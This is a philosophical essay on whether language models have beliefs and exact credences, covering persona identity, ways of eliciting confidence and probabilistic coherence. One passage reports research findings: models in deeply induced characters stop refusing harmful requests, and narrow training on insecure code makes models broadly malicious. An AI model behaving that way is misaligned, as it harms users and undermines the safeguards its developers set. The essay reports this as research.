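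Goldstein and Levinstein describe a more direct argument, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, that models must have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. It has the advantage of starting with something we see every day, but a sceptic will say that models only produce text that looks like an answer. As Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing*, people converse for reasons. We ask a question because we want to know something and believe that the hearer may know it. If answering a question also requires beliefs and desires, Cappelen and Dever assume much of what they want to prove when they say that models answer questions.

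Frankish proposes that we see a chatbot as playing a "chat game" and ascribe to it only the desire to play. On this account, a model that turns down a ten-dollar bet is making a move in the game, so its refusal doesn't show how much it values ten dollars.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a form of interpretationism in *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025). *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that Goldstein and Lederman describe a chatbot's desires as "HHH+0", meaning that it tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also pursues whatever goals the prompt gives it. In a comment on the Substack newsletter pauldfr, Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of geology. He therefore rejects the idea that a chatbot's beliefs are merely "as if" beliefs, although he doesn't think they require structured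 representations inside the model.

None of these arguments shows that a model's attitudes have exact strengths. GPT-4 either intends the new name to refer to Robespierre or it doesn't. We can infer from a list of values such as HHH+0 that a chatbot wants to be helpful and harmless, but not how much help it would give up to avoid a small risk of harm.

### Is the behaviour stable enough?

A chatbot does little except write, but writing can be an action, as when a player in a game makes an accusation or an offer. Goldstein and Levinstein think models' behaviour in games suggests, but does not prove, that the models form the rich plans that beliefs and desires produce.

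A model's goals also usually come from the user. A model that plans a cheap holiday seems to want one only because someone asked for it. A travel agent likewise looks for cheap hotels because she wants to please her customer. This is a good reason to ascribe to the model a general desire to help, but it makes the strength of its other desires harder to measure. If the user says that price matters twice as much as comfort, the model's choices will mostly reveal the user's utilities.

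Conversations are also often short. A believer could exist for only ten minutes, but an interpreter might not see enough choices in that time to work out its credences. Experimenters can collect more choices by restarting a conversation from the same point as often as they like, which they can't do with a person. But each restart is a separate run, so pooling the results assumes that the runs have the same beliefs.

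Sensitivity to prompts is a more serious problem because it threatens the pattern that an interpreter relies on. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is crucial whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. If trivial changes in wording often reverse a model's choices, it may have no such goals. An interpreter can reply that the new wording gave the model new evidence, that its answers are noisy, or that each prompt creates a different believer. Any of these could be right in a particular case, but choosing one after seeing the answers is no better than widening a range to fit each new answer. Beckmann and Butlin note that Goldstein and Lederman want to find entities with coherent and fairly simple beliefs and desires without dividing the system too finely.

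Sceptics also point out that we can explain everything a model writes by its training to predict text. Like an explanation of Dennett's chess computer by its circuits, this explanation counts against the intentional one only if it predicts better. Suppose a model's stated probability always moves towards the last number the user mentioned. The hypothesis that the model copies recent numbers would then predict its answers better than any credence we could attribute to it about the bridge's age.

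### Role play

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has long urged caution about the word "belief". In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he accepts that it is natural to say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, but he says language models need more care because they are built differently from people and often behave like them. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he gives the example of a pot that may or may not be full of water. A simple chatbot can't look into the pot, so it does not share our practice of checking what we say against the world. Shanahan thinks the need for caution gradually lessens as systems gain vision and the ability to act. A model that looks up the bridge's opening date in an archive already does a little of this checking.

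*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), also by Shanahan, discusses chatbots as role players. If we see the underlying model as a simulator, it generates many characters "in superposition". Suppose the model has so far told the user only that the bridge opened before 1900. A cautious historian who is 65% sure or a breezy tour guide who is 80% sure could have written that. As the model writes more, the random choice of tokens helps determine which character the user gets. On this view, before the user asks for a number, there may be no fact about whether the character's credence is 0.65 or 0.8.

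But some roles change a model more than others. Beckmann and Butlin review evidence that an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but that a model does not refuse them when researchers have induced the character more deeply. They also discuss emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in many unrelated ways. This training changes how the model represents truth and falsehood internally, while playing a historical figure mostly doesn't. So when a model plays a flat-earther, the assistant's beliefs may still predict much of what it does.

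### Quasi-beliefs

David Chalmers introduced the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" so that philosophers can discuss what a model seems to believe without first settling whether it really believes anything. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he calls his view quasi-interpretivism. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, using an appropriate method of interpretation. Interpretationists define belief the same way, but Chalmers offers this only as the meaning of a new word.

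The definition of a quasi-belief is easy to satisfy. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's remark that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover it. Congdon therefore thinks the term is too weak to capture what is distinctive about language models. He also objects that one instruction to play a villain can instantly invert a model's quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions about a context than a state of mind.

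Chalmers accepts that models are inconsistent in some areas and have no quasi-beliefs there, but he thinks they are consistent enough elsewhere to have many quasi-beliefs. This seems right for plain facts. A model that says Paris is in France will usually say so however we ask, and will plan a trip accordingly. His view is less clearly right for the bridge, where even the model's ordinary answers vary.

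Calling a model's states "quasi-beliefs" leaves open whether they are real beliefs, but it doesn't help us decide how strong they are. If the best interpretation of the model's behaviour fits a credence of 0.65 and a credence of 0.8 equally well, the model has no determinate quasi-credence either.

### Five candidates for the believer

The most obvious candidate is the model itself, a fixed set of weights, but the weights don't change when a user tells the model something new, and they produce very different behaviour in different contexts. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers, Goldstein and Lederman all reject this candidate, partly because of this variation in behaviour. A particular piece of hardware is also a poor candidate, because one processor may handle many conversations at once, and successive steps of a single conversation may run in New York, Texas and California.

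An instance, the model's run on one conversation, is a better candidate for the believer. It can learn that the user owns the bridge and use this later in the conversation, wherever the hardware is. But a service may also switch models partway through, for example from a fast model to one that reasons for longer. Chalmers therefore prefers a thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation's history from the one before.

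Beckmann and Butlin think a change of model probably brings a new mind. As a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results that it uses in later steps. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. Before Claude had written any of the second line, a representation of the word "rabbit" became active and helped steer the line towards that ending. If a different model took over after the words "His hunger", it would have to reread the text and form its own plan, and might end the line with "habit" instead. Likewise, a new model could read a probability that the old model had written down, but not an estimate that the old model hadn't yet expressed.

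This argument is stronger for representationalists, who care about the internal states that the switch replaces. An interpretationist could still prefer a thread if the conversation carried on just as predictably after the switch. Congdon suggests an extreme case in which two models write alternate tokens of a reply. He expects the reply to be coherent, but concludes that threads, if they exist at all, are as short as a single token. The philosopher Jonathan Birch also doubts that one believer persists through a conversation, because he thinks only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect its steps. The "rabbit" experiment is evidence that something else connects them too, since information that was not in the transcript affected what Claude wrote later.

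The remaining candidates are personas, stable characters with recognisable values and beliefs. Chalmers describes people who write to him about an apparently conscious entity that emerged in their long conversations with a chatbot. He calls the entity "Aura". In an experiment that Beckmann and Butlin discuss, a chat that gradually asked a model to focus on its own experience moved its activations away from those typical of the assistant. Beckmann and Butlin then took an open model, Qwen 3 32B, that had become Aura-like and edited the results it had stored while writing its replies. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials, and the edited model called itself a "language model" in all ten. They call the experiment preliminary, but it suggests that a persona lasts partly because the model draws on its own earlier states.

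A persona could be a believer within a single conversation, so that Aura replaces the assistant partway through. Or it could be a believer across conversations, so that a user who deletes an account and coaxes Aura back has found the same Aura again. Each candidate gives a different answer to the question of how many believers there are:

| Believer | The assistant says 80% in one conversation and 65% in another | The service switches models mid-conversation | The assistant turns into Aura |
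|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | One believer | A second believer takes over | Same believer |
| An instance | Two believers | A second believer takes over | Same believer |
| A thread | Two believers | Same believer | Same believer |
| A persona within one conversation | Two believers | A second believer takes over | A second believer takes over |
| A persona across conversations | One believer | A second believer takes over | A second believer takes over |

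Treating personas as separate agents helps more with the model's desires than with its conflicting answers about the bridge. Aura and the assistant want different things, so separating them makes the desires of each more coherent. But the same helpful assistant gave both 80% and 65%, so treating that persona as one believer across conversations doesn't resolve the conflict. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a similar case, in which two users tell Aura incompatible things about recent events and each version of Aura believes what it is told. They think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because different experiences explain the different beliefs. That reply works less well if nobody has told the assistant anything new about the bridge and its two lines of reasoning diverged only by chance.

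### Counting believers in the same answers

Suppose a user asks the model to think about the bridge's age in two new conversations. In conversation A, it reasons about the ironwork, says 80%, and offers to pay 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the bridge is old. In conversation B, it reasons about the road the bridge carries, says 65%, and offers to sell such a ticket for 70 cents. Assume each cent matters equally.

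If the weights are one believer with exact credences, those credences are incoherent. In A, the believer thinks the bridge is 80% likely to be old, and in B it thinks the bridge is 35% likely not to be old, which adds up to 115%. By buying a bet that the bridge is old at 75 cents and selling the same bet at 70, it loses 5 cents whatever the bridge's age.

If each instance is a believer, the two disagree, but neither has made a mistake. A's believer expects to gain 5 cents by buying a ticket it values at 80 cents, and B's expects to gain 5 cents by selling one it values at 65.

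Or the weights might be one believer with an imprecise credence of 0.65 to 0.8. As with Elga's bets, it could then reasonably make or decline either trade on its own, but it would be foolish to make both. It couldn't coordinate trades made in different conversations, though, because it can't see one conversation from another.

These few answers fit all three interpretations. To learn more, we could copy conversation A just after the model has reasoned about the ironwork, before it gives a number, and ask each copy separately for one. We could do the same with B. If the copies of A cluster around 80% and the copies of B around 65%, the reasoning in each conversation has produced its own view. If both sets of copies scatter from 65% to 80%, the reasoning has made no difference, and the model may have a range, or an exact credence that it reports noisily.

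### The branching experiment

Smolin and Wilder ran an experiment like this on two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases in each of three settings. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a survey experiment would produce the higher average result. Each model reasoned through each case five separate times, from a prompt that did not ask for a number. The researchers then continued each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 750 answers per model in each setting.

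Typically, about half of the variance among the answers to a case came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. For example, if all the answers to a case had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, two answers from different stretches would typically differ by about 14 points, and two from the same stretch by about 10. The other half of the variance need not be random error, because the models reasoned again before giving each number. A share of the variance also doesn't measure how far apart the answers were. If they all fell within two points of each other, the differences between stretches would hardly matter, even if they accounted for half of the variance.

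A second experiment tested whether the differences affected more than the reported numbers. Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 stretches of reasoning per case and asked 16 questions after each, three about probability and 13 about what to do. They inferred a degree of belief from the probability answers and used it to predict the decisions, and also did the reverse. Answers that followed one stretch of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another, so runs of the same model tended to have similar beliefs. Predictions were generally better, and sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same stretch.

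This is good evidence that reasoning changes how these models answer and decide, and that an interpreter can better predict the rest of a run by knowing what the model has already written. It doesn't show how many believers there are, and Smolin and Wilder don't claim that it does. Separate believers could have similar beliefs because they had the same training, and a single believer could reach different beliefs in different runs. Even the five continuations of one stretch are five instances with a shared past. The experiment also covers only two models, neither among the most capable now in use.

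The results make it risky to average answers over many runs and call the average the model's credence. If half of a model's runs settle near 80% after reasoning and the other half near 64%, the average is about 72%, but no run settles near that figure.

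## Can a credence be read from a model's answers or token probabilities?

To estimate how confident a model is, researchers usually ask it for a number, ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer, or read the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of a possible answer. Keeling and Street think that models plausibly have credences, but they argue that nobody has shown that any of these methods tracks them. If the methods fail, "the model is 80% confident that the bridge opened before 1900" could be false even though the model has some other degree of confidence.

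### Asking for a number

Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't directly reveal a model's credence, because the report is sampled text and chance partly determines whether it is correct. They accept, however, that a model is plausibly about 95% sure if nearly all of 100 answers to the same question fall between 93% and 97%. A person with a given credence might likewise name any of several nearby figures.

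Repeating a question doesn't remove an error that all the answers share, and the form of the request can cause such an error. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, described a keen birdwatcher called Tomasz to GPT-6.1 Sol and asked how likely it was that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. The model gave 2% when the prompt requested one number. When asked for five estimates with a weight for each, it gave figures from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. Jhang ran 45 planned tests across several current models to see whether this change of format affected common biases in judgment. Eleven confirmed an effect, and only one of these exceeded the minimum size that Jhang had set in advance as meaningful.

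A later experiment measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them to compute the average. On problems with a known correct probability, asking for weighted estimates instead of unweighted ones raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using the weights instead of ignoring them changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the request itself changed the models' estimates. A shift of two or three points hardly matters for judging whether a model is fairly sure, but it does matter for finding an exact credence.

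A model may also choose the wrong words for its state. In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) told models that a toy was in one of three boxes, then had them choose between saying that it "has to" be or "may" be in a particular box. "Has to" was correct if the story ruled out the other two boxes, and "may" if it ruled out only one. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose correctly 51% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and models with 70 or 72 billion did so 80% to 95% of the time. Both groups did worse when the right word was "may". These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but the result shows that a misleading hedge can come from a poor grasp of the word as well as from misplaced confidence.

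### Counting answers

Suppose a model says in 82 of 100 separate runs that the bridge opened before 1900. Researchers who use the counting method would infer a credence of about 0.82. The count depends on settings that the user controls, however. For each possible token, the network computes a raw score called a logit, and a formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)

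Here xₖ is the logit of token k, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature. If the only possible answers are "yes", with a logit of 2.0, and "no", with a logit of 0.5, then at a temperature of 1 the probability of "yes" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82. At a temperature of 0.5 it is 0.95, and at a temperature of 2 it is 0.68. The weights are the same in all three cases, so if they determine the model's credence, at most one of these probabilities can equal it.

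Another setting, top-p, limits sampling to the most likely tokens, including just enough of them for their combined probability to exceed p. If p is 0.8 and the temperature is 1, "yes" alone is enough, so the model answers "yes" every time. Keeling and Street suggest that setting both the temperature and p to 1 distorts the probabilities least, because every token then keeps the probability the model learned to give it in training.

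The number 1 is arbitrary, since a developer could double every logit and run the model at a temperature of 2 without changing its probabilities. But pretraining fitted those probabilities to real text at a particular setting, and for base models this turns out to be a good reason to prefer that setting. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and treated the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters.

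Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how pretraining works. Suppose the answers to which a model gives 70% probability are right only 60% of the time. The model would predict text better if it lowered that probability, and pretraining should produce such an easy improvement. But the model can make the correction only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

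The explanation doesn't apply to most assistants, because training on people's preferences rewards good responses rather than a match to the frequencies of text. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model, and the version trained on preferences was much worse calibrated than the base model or the version trained only to imitate example answers. Step-by-step reasoning also disrupts calibration, because the model often can't predict its answer before it has worked it out. On school mathematics problems, the most common answer after reasoning was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality of the samples, so a credence read from its share of the samples would be much lower than the model's accuracy warrants.

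A more basic difficulty is that it isn't obvious why a believer's credence should match the frequency of its answers. If you were 82% sure that the bridge was old, and someone asked you "yes or no?" a hundred times while wiping your memory in between, you would probably say yes every time, because yes is the better answer each time. Keeling and Street say that we lack an account of how credence and frequency would match. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why the frequencies often match the base model's accuracy, but they could do so without matching degrees of belief.

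### From tokens to propositions

The third method avoids sampling by reading the probabilities directly. A token probability is about a piece of text, though, while a credence is about a proposition, so we need a rule to get from one to the other. Keeling and Street call such a rule a bridge principle. They consider three, each of which starts with a prompt s that asks the model to affirm or deny a proposition X:

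- **Simple:** cr(X) = p("Yes" | s)
- **Additive:** cr(X) = A, the total probability of "Yes" and all its synonyms
- **Normalised:** cr(X) = A / (A + D), where D is the total probability of "No" and all its synonyms

Suppose the prompt is "Did the bridge open before 1900?" and the model gives these probabilities:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "yes", "Sure" and other synonyms of "Yes" | 0.15 |
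| "No" and its synonyms | 0.20 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| "triangle" and other irrelevant tokens | 0.03 |

The simple principle gives a credence of 0.50, but it leaves out "Sure", which affirms the proposition just as well. The additive principle gives 0.65. It also gives a credence of 0.20 that the bridge did *not* open before 1900, and the two add up to only 0.85 because some of the probability is on "triangle" and "Probably". The normalised principle gives 0.65 / 0.85, or about 0.76, and makes the two credences add up to 1.

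It does so by discarding "Probably" along with "triangle", although "Probably" expresses an attitude to the bridge and "triangle" doesn't. This makes little difference here, since counting "Probably" as a full yes would raise the credence only to 0.79. But if a model gives "Unlikely" a probability of 0.96, "Yes" 0.03 and "No" 0.01, the normalised principle assigns it a credence of 0.75, although it would almost always answer that the claim is unlikely. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to repair this, because the probability of a word like "probably" and the degree of confidence it expresses are on separate scales.

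Researchers can reduce the problem by telling the model to answer only yes or no, or by offering lettered options. But the probability can still depend on how the prompt is worded. "Is it true that the bridge opened before 1900?" means the same as the original question but may give 0.70 instead of 0.76, and none of the three principles determines which prompt to use. We could average over many wordings, but someone has to choose the wordings and their weights.

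This is a strong objection to reading off an exact credence, but a weaker objection to reading off a rough one. If twenty natural wordings all gave values between 0.70 and 0.76, we could reasonably say that the model leans towards yes, but not that its credence is exactly 0.76. If the values ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, we would have no reason to say even that the model leans towards yes.

### Uncertainty about words and about the world

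Synonyms cause more trouble when the answers are longer. Suppose we ask a model ten times when the bridge opened. It says "1883" four times, "It opened in 1883" three times, "In 1883" once and "1911" twice. The model varies its wording a good deal, but it gives only two dates. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, tries to measure only the uncertainty about the date. A language model checks pairs of answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The score is the entropy of the groups:

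H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. Treating the four wordings as four different answers gives an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping them by date gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.72 bits. An entropy of zero means every answer had the same meaning.

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, sampled 16 answers to each question from a small model. In one comparison, the semantic entropy was zero for most questions, which means that the sampled answers to each were all classed as having the same meaning. If we treated the frequencies of the answers as the model's credences, we would have to say that it was completely certain of its answer to each of these questions.

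Even after grouping, different answers need not mean that the model lacks knowledge. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a quiz question about which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup. England and Wales co-hosted it, so a model that knows this could answer "England" in half its runs and "Wales" in the other half. Assigning the model a credence of 0.5 in each answer would misdescribe it. The bridge question has a similar ambiguity if the bridge opened to pedestrians in 1899 and to traffic in 1901.

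### When the methods disagree

If stated confidence and token probabilities were two noisy readings of one credence, they should mostly rise and fall together, but they often don't. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small assistants state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, while the spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. The two measures also disagree in less extreme cases. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence.

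Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested how well stated confidence and token probabilities predict whether a model's answer is right and whether the model will keep it. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose between showing it to a user and saying "I don't know", a choice it hadn't been told about when it gave its rating. Kumaran scored each measure by how often it ranked a right answer above a wrong one, or an answer the model kept above one it withdrew, so 0.5 is chance. In the four models that didn't reason before answering, token probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80 at telling right answers from wrong ones, and stated confidence scored 0.51 to 0.68. But across all eight models, stated confidence predicted the later choices better than it predicted correctness, by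 0.16 on average. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two.

Noise could explain this pattern. If stated confidence is a noisy measure of the evidence, and a model withdraws every answer whose stated confidence falls below some threshold, stated confidence will predict the model's choice better than it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median score of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. The test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence, which is plausible for these models because token probabilities were the best available predictor of correctness.

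Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is better understood as readiness to stand by an answer than as an estimate of its correctness. An interpretationist might still consider it a better candidate for the model's credence than the more accurate token probabilities. A credence is supposed to guide action, and an overconfident person's real credences may be inaccurate. But readiness to stand by an answer, like any choice, also depends on how much the model minds being wrong, so the stated number may mix belief with desire.

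Token probabilities are also hard to interpret in models that reason first. Once a model has written a page of argument ending in "so the bridge must be Victorian", the next "yes" may be almost certain, however doubtful the argument was. Any doubt about the bridge would show up in the other ways the reasoning could have gone, which the probability of the final "yes" doesn't measure. In the four reasoning models Kumaran tested, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven comparisons where both were available.

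### Why calibration does not identify a credence

Two perfectly calibrated methods can disagree about every question, so calibration can't establish which method's number, if either, is the model's credence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. One method assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every answer. Another assigns 0.9 to fifty of the answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.5 to the other fifty, of which 25 are right. Both methods are perfectly calibrated, but if the bridge question is in the more confident half, the first gives its answer 0.7 and the second gives it 0.9.

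A real credence doesn't have to be calibrated. People who are right only 60% of the time when they feel 90% sure still feel 90% sure. And a model could be calibrated merely by imitation, without having real credences.

Researchers can also calibrate the probabilities themselves. Before comparing his measures, Kumaran adjusted the temperature in the softmax formula until the token probabilities matched the models' success rates on a separate set of questions. This is a sensible way to make the probabilities useful, but it doesn't change the model, and the adjusted probabilities depend partly on an answer key that the model never saw. The temperature that gives the best calibration may also differ from 1, in which case the two arguments for a privileged temperature support different values.

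Agreement between methods has a similar weakness if someone trained the model to produce it. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to train models to state confidence that matches how consistently their sampled answers agree, and treats that consistency as the model's internal confidence. If the training works, asking a model for its confidence and counting how often its answers agree will give similar results. But the developers chose to make one match the other, so the match is no evidence that both measure a credence.

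### Upper and lower probabilities

Some newer methods return a range instead of one number. Manchingal and colleagues train five adapters for a small open model. Each adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without altering its original weights. They train all five on the same task data, but with different settings and different random samples of the examples. The lower probability of an answer is the smallest that any adapter gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The system gives a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise it gives all the answers still in contention.

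Suppose the five adapters give "yes" probabilities of 0.82, 0.76, 0.71, 0.66 and 0.58 on the bridge question. The range is 0.58 to 0.82 for "yes" and 0.18 to 0.42 for "no", and the system gives only "yes" as its answer. If a sixth adapter gave "yes" a probability of 0.47, the ranges would become 0.47 to 0.82 for "yes" and 0.18 to 0.53 for "no", and the system would present both answers.

The ranges proved useful on multiple-choice questions, where the systems committed to an answer 73% to 91% of the time and were right in 89% to 98% of those cases. When Manchingal and colleagues replaced the passage that a set of reading questions depended on with a wrong one, the share of questions on which the systems committed fell from 31–48% to 4–8%. The experiments also show why words and meanings need separate treatment. On one set of trivia questions, the adapters almost never agreed on the first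 token, because one of them wrote its answers in lower case and the others used capitals. When the systems grouped whole answers by meaning instead, they committed to answers on some of these questions and were mostly right.

It is less clear that the range is a belief state of the model. Each adapter, combined with the original weights, makes a separate model with its own exact token probabilities. The range describes how much those five models differ, much as a poll of five historians can show disagreement about the bridge even if none of them is undecided. The width also depends on the method. Adding an adapter can widen a range but never narrow it, although in one test the effect on the systems' behaviour levelled off at about four adapters. For longer answers, the software explores only a limited number of continuations and adds the probability of everything it didn't explore to every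 upper bound. Errors in the original model can instead make the range narrower. If it learned a wrong date for the bridge, for example, all five adapters may repeat it.

An interpretationist could still ascribe a range to the whole system of five adapters if it always ran as a unit, because the range would then explain what the system does, including when it declines to commit. But that belief state would belong to the combined system, and we could infer little from it about an ordinary assistant that runs on one set of weights.

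Other designs produce a range of probabilities from a single model. *Random-Set Large Language Models* (Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) proposes a network that can assign probability to sets of tokens as well as to single tokens. It might give 0.5 to "yes", 0.2 to "no" and 0.3 to the set containing both, without dividing that 0.3 between them. The probability of "yes" would then range from 0.5 to 0.8. Because one network produces this range in one step, it belongs to the model in a way that disagreement among adapters doesn't. But it is still a range for the probability of a token, so the problems with synonyms, hedges and equivalent prompts remain.

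Yang and colleagues ask the model for the smallest probability it considers plausible for each answer and the largest it considers defensible. If the lower probabilities add up to more than 1, the software repeats the request until they don't, so some of the consistency in the results comes from the software. To test whether the ranges were meaningful, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini puzzles in which it had to work out from examples how a rule scrambled words. As the number of examples grew, the model made fewer mistakes and its ranges narrowed, but its ordinary confidence scores did not improve. When random changes to the examples' capital letters made several answers equally acceptable, the ordinary scores showed more uncertainty, but the width of the ranges hardly changed.

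A range should behave this way if it reflects a lack of evidence. On real questions, the ranges helped more with one model than another. At detecting wrong answers on a broad academic test, they scored 0.79 against 0.73 for ordinary confidence with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 0.862 against 0.859 with GPT-5. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume the models' reports are roughly rational and can't fully verify this. A model with an exact credence, or with none, would still give two numbers if prompted for them. The range would be more convincing as a description of the model's own state if the model also refused to trade at prices inside it and traded readily at prices outside it.

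## Do the probabilities that models give fit together?

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.70 that a bridge opened before 1900, and a probability of 0.45 that it did not. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but a fully rational agent could not have both as credences, because the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the probability axioms. This doesn't depend on whether they are accurate, so we can see that these two are incoherent without knowing when the bridge opened.

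Coherence matters especially to interpretationists, because their method assumes that the system is roughly rational. Each answer in a coherent set limits how an interpreter can read the others, so a large set leaves fewer rival interpretations. If the answers are incoherent, the interpreter has to decide whether the model misreported a credence, changed its credence between answers, or is too irrational for the method to work. If the answers came from two conversations, the interpreter also has to consider whether they belong to two different believers.

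### A guaranteed loss

The classic argument for coherence goes back to Ramsey and uses bets. Suppose the model treats its credences as fair prices. It will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the bridge is old, and up to 45 cents for one that pays $1 if it is not. A bookmaker sells it both tickets for $1.15. Exactly one of them pays out, so the model loses 15 cents either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

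The argument works for any credence a in a claim and b in its negation. If a + b is more than 1, the bookmaker sells the agent both tickets and keeps a + b − 1. If a + b is less than 1, the bookmaker buys both tickets from the agent and keeps 1 − (a + b). The agent avoids a sure loss only if a + b = 1.

Bruno de Finetti proved a general version of this result in the 1930s. As Andrews states the theorem, an agent's credences in a finite set of claims allow no Dutch book if and only if some probability function assigns the same numbers to those claims. So if a model's answers allow no Dutch book, no other check of those answers could find a violation of the probability axioms.

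The size of the loss shows how incoherent the credences are. Andrews measures the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee when the tickets' face values add up to one dollar. In our example, the bookmaker sells two 50-cent tickets for a total of 57.5 cents and pays out 50 cents, making a profit of 7.5 cents. Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) gives a short proof of the known result that this profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences, where distance is the largest change to any one credence. Here the nearest coherent credences are 0.625 and 0.375, each 0.075 away from the model's answer.

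An interpreter who wants to give this model exact, coherent credences therefore has to change at least one of its answers by 7.5 percentage points or more. Keeping the first answer gives a credence of 0.70 that the bridge is old, keeping the second gives 0.55, and scaling both down in proportion gives about 0.61. The two answers give the interpreter no reason to prefer one way of making them coherent over another.

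The state behind the answers might also be a coherent range of credences. Ana's credence ran from 0.55 to 0.70, so she would pay at most 55 cents for the "old" ticket and 30 cents for the other, and no bookmaker could sell her the pair at a profit. But if we made her give single numbers and she reported the top of her range for each, she would say 0.70 and 0.45, which add up to 1.15.

### Early tests

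In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson tested small networks trained from scratch on an artificial language. Its sentences could say only which of two items came first in an order. Each training text was consistent, but the networks did not combine them into a consistent whole. Their credences in a sentence and its opposite added to 1, yet some networks broke more than 15% of the constraints that follow from transitivity. The networks became more coherent after further training on texts generated from their own strongest beliefs. Betz and Richardson suggest that rational behaviour of this kind would let us take Dennett's intentional stance towards a model.

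In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models for probabilities about future weather and politics, using a separate prompt for each question. For any events A and B, the probability of A plus the probability of "B and not A" should equal the probability of "A or B". The models' answers broke rules like this one in much the same pattern as people's answers do, though the errors were smaller for larger models.

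Zhu and Griffiths point out that coherent credences could lie behind such answers. Suppose an agent estimates a probability by drawing N samples from its real credence, θ, and then shifts the estimate towards one-half. In the version they favour, its average answer is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

where β sets the strength of the shift. If N = 10 and β = 1, real credences of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7 in the three events become answers of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.67. The real credences obey the rule, but the first two answers add up to 0.75 instead of 0.67. The answers for a claim and its negation would still add up to 1 on average, so a negation test would miss the distortion. This is a possible explanation of the models' answers, not an established one. A model that always answered 0.5 would break the rule in the same direction, and it need not have any credences at all.

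### One conversation or many

Andrews recommends testing coherence within one role, since it is not clear that a model playing two roles should give matching probabilities. The same caution applies to comparing probabilities across separate conversations if each conversation involves a different believer.

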